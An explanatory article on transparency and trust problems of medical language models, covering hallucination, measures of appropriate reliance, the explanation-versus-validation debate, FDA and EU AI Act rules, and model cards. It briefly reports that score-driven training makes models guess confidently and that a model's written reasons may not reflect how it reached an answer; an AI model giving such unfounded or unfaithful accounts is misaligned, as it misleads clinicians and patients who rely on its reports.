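# Large Language Models in Healthcare: Transparency and Trust Problems and Their Proposed Remedies

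## What is hidden from the users of medical language models

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on large amounts of text that answers by generating likely continuations of its input. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known products built on LLMs. Doctors and nurses use them to summarise records, draft letters, suggest diagnoses and look up treatments, and many patients use them at home to ask about their symptoms and test results. Some hospitals also run LLMs inside their electronic health record systems.

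Much of the medical criticism of these systems concerns transparency, meaning the availability of information about how developers built a model, how well it performs, how it reached an output, or whether anyone used it. Without this information, users have to judge an answer mainly by its text, which is a poor basis for judgment.

### How a model arrives at a medical answer

An LLM breaks a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into numbers. As Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a mechanism called self-attention then identifies the words that matter most in the context. The model uses billions of adjustable values, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and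 repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. During training, the developer runs very large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later rounds of training, often based on human ratings, favour replies that people find helpful.

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which antibiotic to give for a bladder infection. The model will assign a substantial probability to several drug names, because they all appear in similar sentences in its training text. It then selects one, usually with some randomness, so the same question may produce a different drug the next day. The dose and duration that follow are likely continuations of a sentence about that drug, and they read just as well if the drug is wrong for this patient.

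A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the sources or the patient's record. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to the statistics of training, because a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones of the same form will produce some of each. In one of their examples, a model gave three different wrong dates for a person's birthday, since any date is a plausible way to end the sentence. Medicine has many facts like this, such as the dose of a rarely used drug or whether a particular patient stopped taking a tablet last week.

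Testing adds to the problem, according to the same group's later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A typical test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know," so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

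OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls a change of this kind a straightforward fix, provided the main tests on which developers compete adopt it. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, hold that hallucinations cannot be fixed, so any clinical use must allow for them. The disagreement makes limited difference to a clinician, because a model that declines to answer more often will state fewer falsehoods, but its remaining answers will still look alike whether they are right or wrong. A human colleague who is unsure tends to hesitate or look something up, whereas an LLM's prose may show no sign of uncertainty.

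### Four things that users cannot see

The phrase "black box" covers several complaints that call for different remedies. Users may not know what data a model was trained on, how it was tested, how it works internally, what evidence supports a particular answer, or that AI was involved.

Developers of commercial models often disclose little about the text they trained on. Fareed, Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, describe the training data and safety mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude models as opaque, and find that the internal workings of Google's models are undocumented. General practice trainees in a German interview study, *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, worried about unclear data sources and possible commercial interests. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of Using Large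 Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, note that one early ChatGPT model was trained on text only up to September 2021, and that local antibiotic guidelines differ from general ones because microbes differ from place to place. A model's antibiotic advice may therefore be out of date or suited to another country, and the doctor has no way to tell.

Test results raise a similar difficulty, because a high score may partly reflect memory if the training text included published exam questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) addressed this by building one of their test sets from case reports published after the models' training ended. A score also applies only to the version tested, and Moëll and Sand Aronsson point out that the version behind a chat window can change without the user seeing it.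 Hospitals that buy a system and regulators that assess it need all of this in detail. A clinician can manage with the end date of the training text, the tasks on which the model has been tested, and the patient groups for whom it does badly. Patients also have a claim to know about those groups. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that people from populations underrepresented in the data may have sound reasons to decline an LLM's involvement.

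Even complete documentation of the data would not show how the model calculates its answer. In a hypothetical case from Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a junior doctor in an emergency department enters the symptoms of a patient with atypical chest pain and subtle changes on the electrocardiogram. The model ranks muscular pain and anxiety highest because those patterns are frequent in its training data. The doctor delays the blood test for heart damage, and the heart attack is diagnosed late. Such a ranked list does not show whether the electrocardiogram affected the ranking.

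*Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a study of 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, in which a pneumonia classifier (an image model, not an LLM) achieved good results by exploiting spurious correlations instead of valid features of the images. According to *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, there is no established way to validate how an LLM reaches a decision. Such a method would probably be most useful to regulators and to hospital staff who investigate incidents. A treating doctor has little use for a map of the model's parameters but needs reasons to give the patient. *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of empirical studies, found six that reported difficulties with opaque systems, particularly where professionals struggled to interpret and explain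 the results. An LLM will write out reasons on request, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

A doctor can often use an LLM's answer without knowing how the model produced it, if the answer comes with evidence to check. In another of Moëll and Sand Aronsson's scenarios, a physician asks an LLM whether two common drugs interact and is told that there is no major interaction. The reply may be correct, but it may also miss a rare interaction or ignore the patient's poor kidney function. Its wording does not show whether it is based on a current database, an old textbook or no source at all. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Aljohani, Hou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that LLMs lack effective ways to trace claims back to their sources. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this problem by giving the model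 documents found by a search, from which it answers, usually with citations. But an answer can carry relevant-looking citations and still not reflect what the documents say. Clinicians need evidence they can check when they make a decision. Patients who consult a chatbot alone need it at least as much and will usually find it harder to judge.

Some people affected by a model's output never see the model. In another scenario from Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a hospital resident uses an LLM to write a discharge summary. The model misreads a note about stopping a drug and lists the drug as continued. The resident skims the text and signs it, the patient's primary care physician keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. If the document carries only the resident's signature, the physician will read the medication list as a colleague's account and have no special reason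 to check it against the notes. The patient cannot question or refuse an AI system they don't know about. Hospitals may also be unaware that a model was used, for instance when a specialist pastes case details into a public chatbot on a personal phone. A regulator will struggle to connect an injury with a product that is missing from the record.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

People sometimes present transparency as a way to win users' trust. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will perform a given task well, whereas reliance is acting on its output, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

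A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how people will act. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and warn that users can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* argues that trust depends on an institution's backing as well as the model's performance, which suggests that a hospital logo could make people trust a chatbot more without making it more accurate.

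Schemmer and colleagues recount that earlier research mostly tried to increase people's acceptance of AI advice. When the advice is imperfect, accepting more of it means accepting more errors. They describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after incorrect advice. A better aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. A dermatologist might rely heavily on a model for common rashes and hardly at all for rare genetic disorders, if the model's test results justify the difference.

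Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors are random, with no pattern a person could recognise, the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. In that case, a user should always follow a model that is right far more often than they are. When errors are systematic, a user who can spot them may do better than either the user or the model alone. Hidden information matters because users may need it to spot these errors. A doctor who knows that the training text predates a change in guidelines, or who can open the source behind a claim, has some means of recognising an error. Without such means, the doctor can no more recognise systematic errors than random ones.

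### Two rates that measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means adopting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have the user record an answer before seeing the advice and a final answer afterwards. Without that first answer, nobody can tell whether correct advice changed the user's mind or only matched what the user already thought. They then calculate two rates, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates. In words:

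- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the user adopts the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the user keeps the answer.

Ideally both rates would be 100%. Neither rate includes cases in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong.

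An invented example shows what average accuracy can hide. Two hospital departments use the same AI system on the same 100 cases. In both departments, the doctors' first answers are right in 70 cases.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Finally right, department A | Finally right, department B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 15 |
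| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 83 | 83 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 83% in both departments. Department A has an RAIR of 80% (20/25) but an RSR of only 30% (3/10), while department B has an RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 80%. Because of the system, doctors abandon seven correct answers in department A and two in department B. Department B's more cautious doctors also leave more of their own mistakes uncorrected, so the totals match. The results still differ for patients, since seven people in department A received a wrong decision that they would have avoided without the system.

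Chanda and colleagues found a milder version of this among real doctors. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology made 736 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, read a retrieval-based assistant's answer, and then answered again. Mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3%. RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians gave up a correct answer in roughly a third of the cases where the assistant contradicted it with a wrong one.

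The published counts also bear on the objection about following the model every time, because they imply that the assistant was right in about 87.5% of decisions. Physicians who copied every answer would therefore have done better than these physicians did. But they would have lost all 48 of the correct initial answers where the assistant was wrong, whereas these physicians lost 17. Physicians who always chose the right answer when either they or the assistant had it would have reached 94%, a fairly large improvement of about 6.5 percentage points over copying.

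The RSR figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%, because it rests on only those 48 decisions. Better models will make wrong advice rarer still, so a hospital will need either many more decisions or a test with planted errors to measure this rate. There is also little evidence on clinicians. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used participants without relevant expertise. Sixteen reported accuracy, but only nine reported RSR. Neither rate applies when a doctor starts from an AI-written draft and never forms a first answer.

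### Which criticisms recur most

Wrong answers attract more criticism than opacity does. Yarar and colleagues examined 42 systematic reviews of concerns about LLMs in health care and counted, by profession, the reviews that raised each theme. Summed across professions, 41 reviews raised legal, ethical and safety concerns, 39 raised data quality and reliability (which includes hallucination), and 23 raised transparency and reproducibility. The researchers rated 40 of the 42 reviews critically low in quality and the other two low, and could not establish how far the reviews drew on the same studies.

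Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, find a similar order for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. Of their 58 sources, 41 discuss safety, reliability and hallucination, 22 accountability, 19 bias, 15 transparency and explainability, and only four human oversight. Fareed and colleagues put bias first, with seven of 27 studies, ahead of safety, transparency and accountability with four each. Their result seems a weak reason to doubt the general picture, because their sample was small and their method sorted most studies under a single issue.

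Health professionals rank their concerns similarly. Among 335 respondents to the survey *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, 75.5% were concerned about errors in decision-making, 73.1% about bias, 51.3% about overreliance and 45.7% about a lack of transparency. These counts measure how often people raise a concern, not how much harm is involved. The categories also overlap, since an error does the most damage when nobody can see it. None of the three reviews treats undisclosed use of AI as a separate theme. The closest category in the review by Li and colleagues is autonomy, consent and trust, with 16 sources.

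Researchers seldom measure explainability or verifiability, which critics say medical LLMs lack. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) classified 247 studies that had tested LLMs on health care tasks, from a search in January 2025. Of these studies, 57.9% assessed accuracy, 6.1% explainability and 4.5% verifiability. The explainability figure is inflated because the category includes measures of readability, and a readable answer may still give a doctor no way to check it.

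## Deciding how much explanation a clinical use requires

A hospital considering an LLM tool has to decide whether to require explanations, validation, or both. An explanation gives reasons with each output, which a doctor can use to judge that particular answer. Validation means testing the tool on cases with known answers, preferably at several hospitals, to find out how often each kind of answer is right. Ideally, it also measures whether patients do better. Researchers disagree about which protects patients better, and the answer seems to depend a good deal on the task.

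### The case for explanation

*Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) argues that developers must address explainability before hospitals use LLMs widely, because clinicians and patients need to be able to tell whether an output is correct and how the system used the patient's data. Suppose a model recommends a drug for high blood pressure. If it gives no reasons, the doctor can only compare the recommendation with what they would have prescribed anyway. If it gives the absence of kidney disease as a reason, a doctor who knows the patient has kidney disease will spot the mistake.

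Doctors must also justify their decisions to patients and courts, and a computer's suggestion is a poor justification. Mesinovic and colleagues cite legal research on European data protection and health law concluding that clinicians need a sufficient grasp of the medical factors behind an output, even when it is only a recommendation. They add that AI tools for diagnosing diabetic eye disease performed satisfactorily but met with challenges because clinicians could not explain the results well enough.

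An explanation can sometimes reveal a fault that a good test score hides. In one well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Their death rate was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could read and correct. Critics of explanation can correctly reply that the network was right about patients who received the usual care and that a test of the intended use would have exposed the danger, but somebody would have had to think of running that test.

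Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation on similar grounds. In the 2022 version, they call it the main tool against a loss of control that clinical validation alone cannot prevent. The worry may be that a validated system will eventually be used on a patient unlike any in its tests, and staff who see only its conclusions will get no warning.

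In practice, researchers who call for explanation also call for validation. Mesinovic and colleagues, for example, want rigorous validation and accept that the reasons an LLM writes are often not factually grounded.

### The case for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that rigorous validation is a more direct way to get what people want from explanation. If a hospital worries that a model does worse for women, it can measure the model's accuracy for women, which would be faster and more reliable than reading the model's explanations case by case.

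Critics also doubt that the available explanations reflect how the models actually work. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a substantial share of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market use models that people cannot interpret. Requiring explanations would therefore mean adding a second model to explain the first. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the second model matched the first perfectly, there would be no black box left to explain. If it does not match, the explanation is wrong somewhere, or at least nobody knows whether it is right. They would rather have qualified experts certify a system's performance against established knowledge and real outcomes. An LLM can write out its own reasons without a second model, but those reasons may not reflect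 how it works either.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that such explanations are approximations but argues that they can still be useful. They may give users a working understanding of the system, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can settle these claims, and the results may well differ between tools.

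Another argument for putting validation first comes from medical history. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, again because of a plausible theory of how the drugs worked. These explanations persuaded experts, and the treatments harmed patients. Some philosophers conclude that a hospital accepts avoidable misdiagnoses when it picks a less accurate system because that system is easier to understand.

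That conclusion is weaker for LLMs than for the image classifiers and risk scores covered in the older papers. Mesinovic and colleagues point out that methods that make an LLM set out several lines of reasoning can also improve its performance. A hospital can often get reasons from the same model without giving up accuracy. However, the reasons take up some of its doctors' time, and doctors may accept a wrong answer because the rationale is fluent.

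The possible gain from explanations is also limited. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, an explanation that helped physicians choose between their own answer and the assistant's could have raised accuracy by at most about 6.5 percentage points over always copying the assistant. But without validation, nobody would have known that copying worked so well. This seems a good reason to choose validation over explanation if a hospital can afford only one.

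### How far the comparison with doctors holds

Medicine already depends on judgments that nobody can fully explain. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and struggle to say how. Zohny (2025), in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, argues that some LLM systems are now better than doctors at explaining their judgments. Their inner workings remain opaque, but they have what Zohny calls "reasoning transparency", meaning they set out in ordinary language the steps and considerations behind an output.

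Zohny's example is AMIE, a Google LLM system for clinical conversations. One part talks with the patient, and another analyses the case, lists the concerns and options, and links its recommendations to clinical guidelines. In a blinded comparison using simulated patients, reviewers found that AMIE's treatment recommendations agreed with guidelines 89% to 93% of the time across three visits, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. The reviewers preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%, with no preference in the rest.

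These results are impressive, but they measure performance. They would be just as good a reason to use AMIE if it gave no reasons, so they arguably support Ghassemi's position more than Zohny's. The guideline links are better evidence of transparency because a doctor can open the guideline and check. Zohny accepts that some of the written reasoning may be justification after the fact and therefore suggests giving the links more weight. Writing out the reasoning may still improve the answers, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached them. Zohny reports a hallucination rate of 0.7% for models that write out their reasoning in this setting and more than 5% for models that do not.

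Comparing LLMs to doctors is fair insofar as doctors also rationalise after the fact and cannot inspect their own brains. The comparison is weaker on other grounds for trust. Patients trust doctors partly because of their training, professional norms and willingness to answer questions. A doctor can lose a licence, but an LLM cannot be penalised in this way, so responsibility falls on whoever acts on its answer. A fault in a popular model could also affect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients. However, a hospital can test an LLM on thousands of cases, which it could never do with a doctor, so it can reasonably expect far more validation of an LLM than of a new doctor.

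### How far the comparison with drugs holds

If good evidence of benefit is enough to justify using a drug without fully understanding how it works, it may also be enough for an LLM. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people would say that doctors should have withheld these drugs until someone could explain them.

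But a lithium tablet today contains the same substance as it did in the trials, whereas an LLM's answers can change between runs and between versions, as Mesinovic and colleagues note. A drug trial also concerns a particular condition and a limited range of doses, while doctors can ask an LLM almost anything. The comparison with drugs would hold fairly well if a hospital fixed the version, limited the tool to the tasks it had tested and repeated the tests after every update.

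An LLM tested as thoroughly as a drug would still differ from one, because a doctor can check a proposed diagnosis against the patient's record and find that it is wrong, but can't tell by looking at a tablet that it will fail in a particular patient. Even a well-tested LLM gets some cases wrong, and checkable reasons give the doctor a chance to catch these errors.

The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard for validation. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials before approval fail there. A hospital that cites lithium to defend using an unexplained LLM should have trial evidence of similar quality, and a high score on a medical exam is much weaker evidence than that.

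### Explanation for reasoning tasks only

In *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (*Algorithms*, 2026), Raghupathi proposes matching the amount of explanation to the task. Clinical reasoning tasks (diagnosis, choice of treatment, prognosis and risk assessment) should come with a comprehensive explanation, because a clinician has to weigh several considerations and answer for the result. Functional tasks, such as scheduling appointments, managing supplies and cleaning up images, don't involve a judgment about an individual patient's care. For these, the hospital needs proof that the system performs reliably, and explaining every appointment slot would waste people's time. Functional systems still require disclosure of how often they fail, in what ways, and whether they do worse for some groups of patients.

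Raghupathi places tools that direct clinicians' attention, such as sepsis warnings and triage software, in the middle of three tiers. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert needs to know what triggered it and how confident the system is, but probably doesn't need a full explanation. To assign a tool to a tier, a hospital would consider how far the output determines a patient's care, whether an error is reversible, and how regulators classify the system.

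On this account, a comprehensive explanation identifies the information that influenced the output, puts that information in medical terms, and gives reasons for acting on the output. For a cancer treatment, the reasons would cover the alternatives, the evidence for each, the uncertainties, and how the patient's values might affect the choice. This is a lot to read, and Raghupathi makes an exception for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, when staff should act first and go through the reasons afterwards. The exception makes earlier testing more important, because little else protects the patient.

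Raghupathi derives the scheme from systems theory and existing literature, and acknowledges that it still needs testing in trials. A more immediate problem is that the scheme classifies software by its official function, while the danger often comes from the content of a particular output.

### Applying the distinction to three uses

Two classifications seem too lenient about summarising records. Raghupathi groups automated documentation with functional tasks, and Mesinovic and colleagues rate documentation and discharge summaries as low risk, needing only basic traceability. But in Moëll and Sand Aronsson's discharge scenario, a wrong medication list puts a patient back in hospital. By Raghupathi's own test of reversibility, that is much worse than an operational inconvenience.

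A summary doesn't need reasons in the way that a diagnosis does, because its reader mainly needs to know where each statement comes from. A link from "continues warfarin" to the dated note it came from would be more useful than a paragraph about why the model included the drug. Links cannot show what the model left out, so the hospital also needs to validate the summaries, for example by having clinicians count how often they omit an allergy, a drug or an abnormal result.

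Messages to patients are harder to classify, and Raghupathi does not discuss them. A reply that confirms an appointment is functional, but a reply to a patient who has had a tight chest since starting a new tablet involves a judgment about urgency, even if the software is officially used only for drafting. The closest category in Mesinovic and colleagues' scheme is patient education material, which they rate as moderate risk. They ask for explanations suited to the patient's level of literacy. This is sensible for the patient, but the clinician who approves the draft also needs to see which parts of the record, and which guideline, if any, the advice is based on.

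A hospital could treat any draft that mentions symptoms, test results or drugs as clinical reasoning and allow lighter checks for the rest. It would also have to validate the sorting, because a message about chest pain misclassified as routine would get only the lighter check.

Proposing a diagnosis is a reasoning task. Mesinovic and colleagues ask for a stepwise rationale and cross-references to guidelines when a clinician oversees the recommendation, and for full transparency and auditability when software triages patients or suggests treatment autonomously. The doctor should see the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis, and any important information that is missing. In the chest pain case from Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a list of reasons that never mentioned the electrocardiogram might have prompted the junior doctor to order the blood test sooner, but it might also have made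 muscular pain sound more convincing. The hospital therefore also needs validation, with separate results for the conditions that are most dangerous to miss.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the amount of explanation a tool provides can determine whether the FDA regulates it. The FDA oversees medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. It is not legally binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

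1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

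For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how the software works, what data they relied on and what clinical studies found. The output should show relevant patient information and flag anything missing or unexpected. None of this requires a doctor to examine the model's internal workings. Much of it is validation evidence, so the FDA's idea of a reviewable basis includes both sides of the philosophical dispute.

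In one FDA example, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies because it names the practice guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates missing data. Another tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It does not qualify because its developer has not adequately disclosed which information the tool considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

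A product that fails the test is not banned, but it counts as a device, and the developer may need clearance or approval before selling it. If the software meets the other three criteria, the developer can avoid the FDA's device rules by giving doctors enough information to check the recommendation.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device. Like Raghupathi, the FDA assumes that explanation is of little use in an emergency, but it relies on regulation instead. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways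 from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not clarified when a decision is time-critical, and an article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

All three uses above can qualify for the exemption in some form. The FDA's examples include patient summaries, such as discharge papers, that meet the fourth criterion. Software that suggests several possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can also qualify. If it offers only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules as long as a professional reviews and finalises the result. A tool that drafts messages for a clinician could presumably qualify on similar terms. Software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients or their carers is a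 device.

The fourth criterion may be difficult for LLMs to meet. The FDA wants doctors to be able to judge whether the underlying data represent their own patients, which is hard when the developer has not disclosed the training text. A tool that answers from named and dated guidelines has a better chance. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, and the FDA mentions it only as one of several possible methods. It is hard to predict whether the FDA would accept an LLM's written explanation of its own answer.

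### The EU AI Act's rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its main rules on explanation and oversight apply to high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, a few of which involve health care, such as triage of emergency patients and decisions about who is eligible for public health services.

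Article 13, on transparency, requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the hospital using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Neither article explicitly requires written reasons with every output, although staff may find it hard to interpret a diagnosis that comes without any.

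Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient whom triage software sends to the back of an emergency queue may have this right, while a patient whose doctor followed a diagnostic LLM probably does not if the LLM is high-risk only because it is a medical device. This is odd, because the case for explanation is strongest in diagnosis.

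Most of these rules do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties in Chapter III, which includes Articles 13 and 14. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the separate transparency duties in Article 50, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026.

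That was also the Act's general starting date, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, so the right to explanation formally already exists. But that right depends on a high-risk category whose rules do not start until December 2027, and its practical force before then is doubtful. The postponement was partly due to delays in writing the technical standards for high-risk systems. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared.

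Many tools that summarise records or draft messages will probably remain outside the high-risk class, because they are neither medical devices nor listed in Annex III. Diagnostic tools that count as devices already need clinical evidence under the EU's separate medical device law. For now, a European hospital that also wants the reasons behind an output will mostly have to ask for them in its contract with the developer.

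## Finding out what the developer has disclosed

The company selling an LLM tool holds much of the evidence a hospital needs to judge it. The hospital can test the tool on its own patients, but it can't tell from the outputs what text the developer used for training, which patients took part in earlier tests, or whether the model changed last month.

In August 2022, the California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about the commercial decision tools they used (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, because vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this made the results fairer. The department does not give the number of hospitals, so it is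 hard to tell how common each problem was.

With LLMs, the seller may not have the answers either. A company that sells software for drafting replies to patients may have built it on a model from OpenAI or Google. In that case, the company will know little more about the training text than the hospital does.

### What a useful model card contains

A model card is a structured document that states a model's purpose, data, performance and known limits. A US rule called HTI-1, discussed below, required 31 such items, or "source attributes", for some medical software. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists the nine categories they fall into. The attributes make a good template even where no law requires them.

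| Category | What the developer states | What the hospital can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Who built and funded the tool, and what its output represents | Whether the tool measures what the hospital cares about |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Whether the planned use is one the developer had in mind |
| Out-of-scope use | Known risks, limits and unsuitable settings | Which wards, patients or tasks to exclude |
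| Development data | How the developer selected the training data, whom they represent, and which personal characteristics the tool uses | Whether the hospital's own patients are similar enough |
| Fairness process | Steps taken to find and reduce bias | Which comparisons between patient groups to repeat |
| External validation | Who tested the tool elsewhere, where and on whom | Whether to start with a small trial |
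| Performance | Accuracy and fairness in the original data and elsewhere, and any studies of patient outcomes | How many errors to expect and how much checking to pay for |
| Maintenance | How the developer monitors the tool after release | What the hospital must monitor itself |
| Updates | How often the tool changes and how the developer corrects faults | When to repeat the hospital's own tests |

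The description of the output can expose a serious fault. The California Department of Justice cites an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It estimated medical need from past health costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A buyer who read that the output was predicted cost would have had reason to ask whether cost was a fair measure of need.

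The intended use matters for similar reasons. At the University of California San Francisco, a model predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. Staff double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than other patients. They might have helped these patients by using the same predictions to offer transport or a reminder call.

A performance figure is useful only if the developer also explains what it measured and how many cases it checked. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records with generative AI, over allegedly false claims about the software's accuracy. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.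 A hospital that asked how many summaries the company had checked, and what it counted as severe, could have judged the claim without access to the model.

The 31 items suit a tool that produces one kind of output, such as a sepsis score. An LLM's card should also give separate results for each task, the model's exact version and the cutoff date of its training text. If the tool answers from retrieved documents, the hospital needs to know which documents it uses and who keeps them current.

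### How a missing item can change the decision

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 messages from patients each month, of which 200 are urgent. It is considering an LLM that flags urgent messages, and plans to let unflagged messages wait until the next working day. According to the model card, the tool flagged 95% of urgent messages in testing and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. At these rates, the tool would miss 10 urgent messages a month. The hospital might accept that if its current system misses more.

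The card does not describe the patients who wrote the test messages, so the hospital asks and learns that every message was in English. Because 30% of its own messages are in Spanish, it runs a trial and finds that the tool catches only 70% of urgent Spanish messages. If urgent messages are equally common in both languages, the tool will miss 7 of 140 urgent messages in English and 18 of 60 in Spanish, or 25 in all. The hospital would be wise to use the tool only for English messages and have a nurse read the Spanish ones as they arrive.

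The test population also affects the workload. If half of the test messages were urgent, about 90% of the tool's flags in the test would have been correct. In this hospital's inbox, even with the advertised accuracy, the tool would flag 190 urgent messages and 980 others, so about 16% of its flags would be correct. Nurses may stop treating the tool's flags as urgent if five in six are false alarms.

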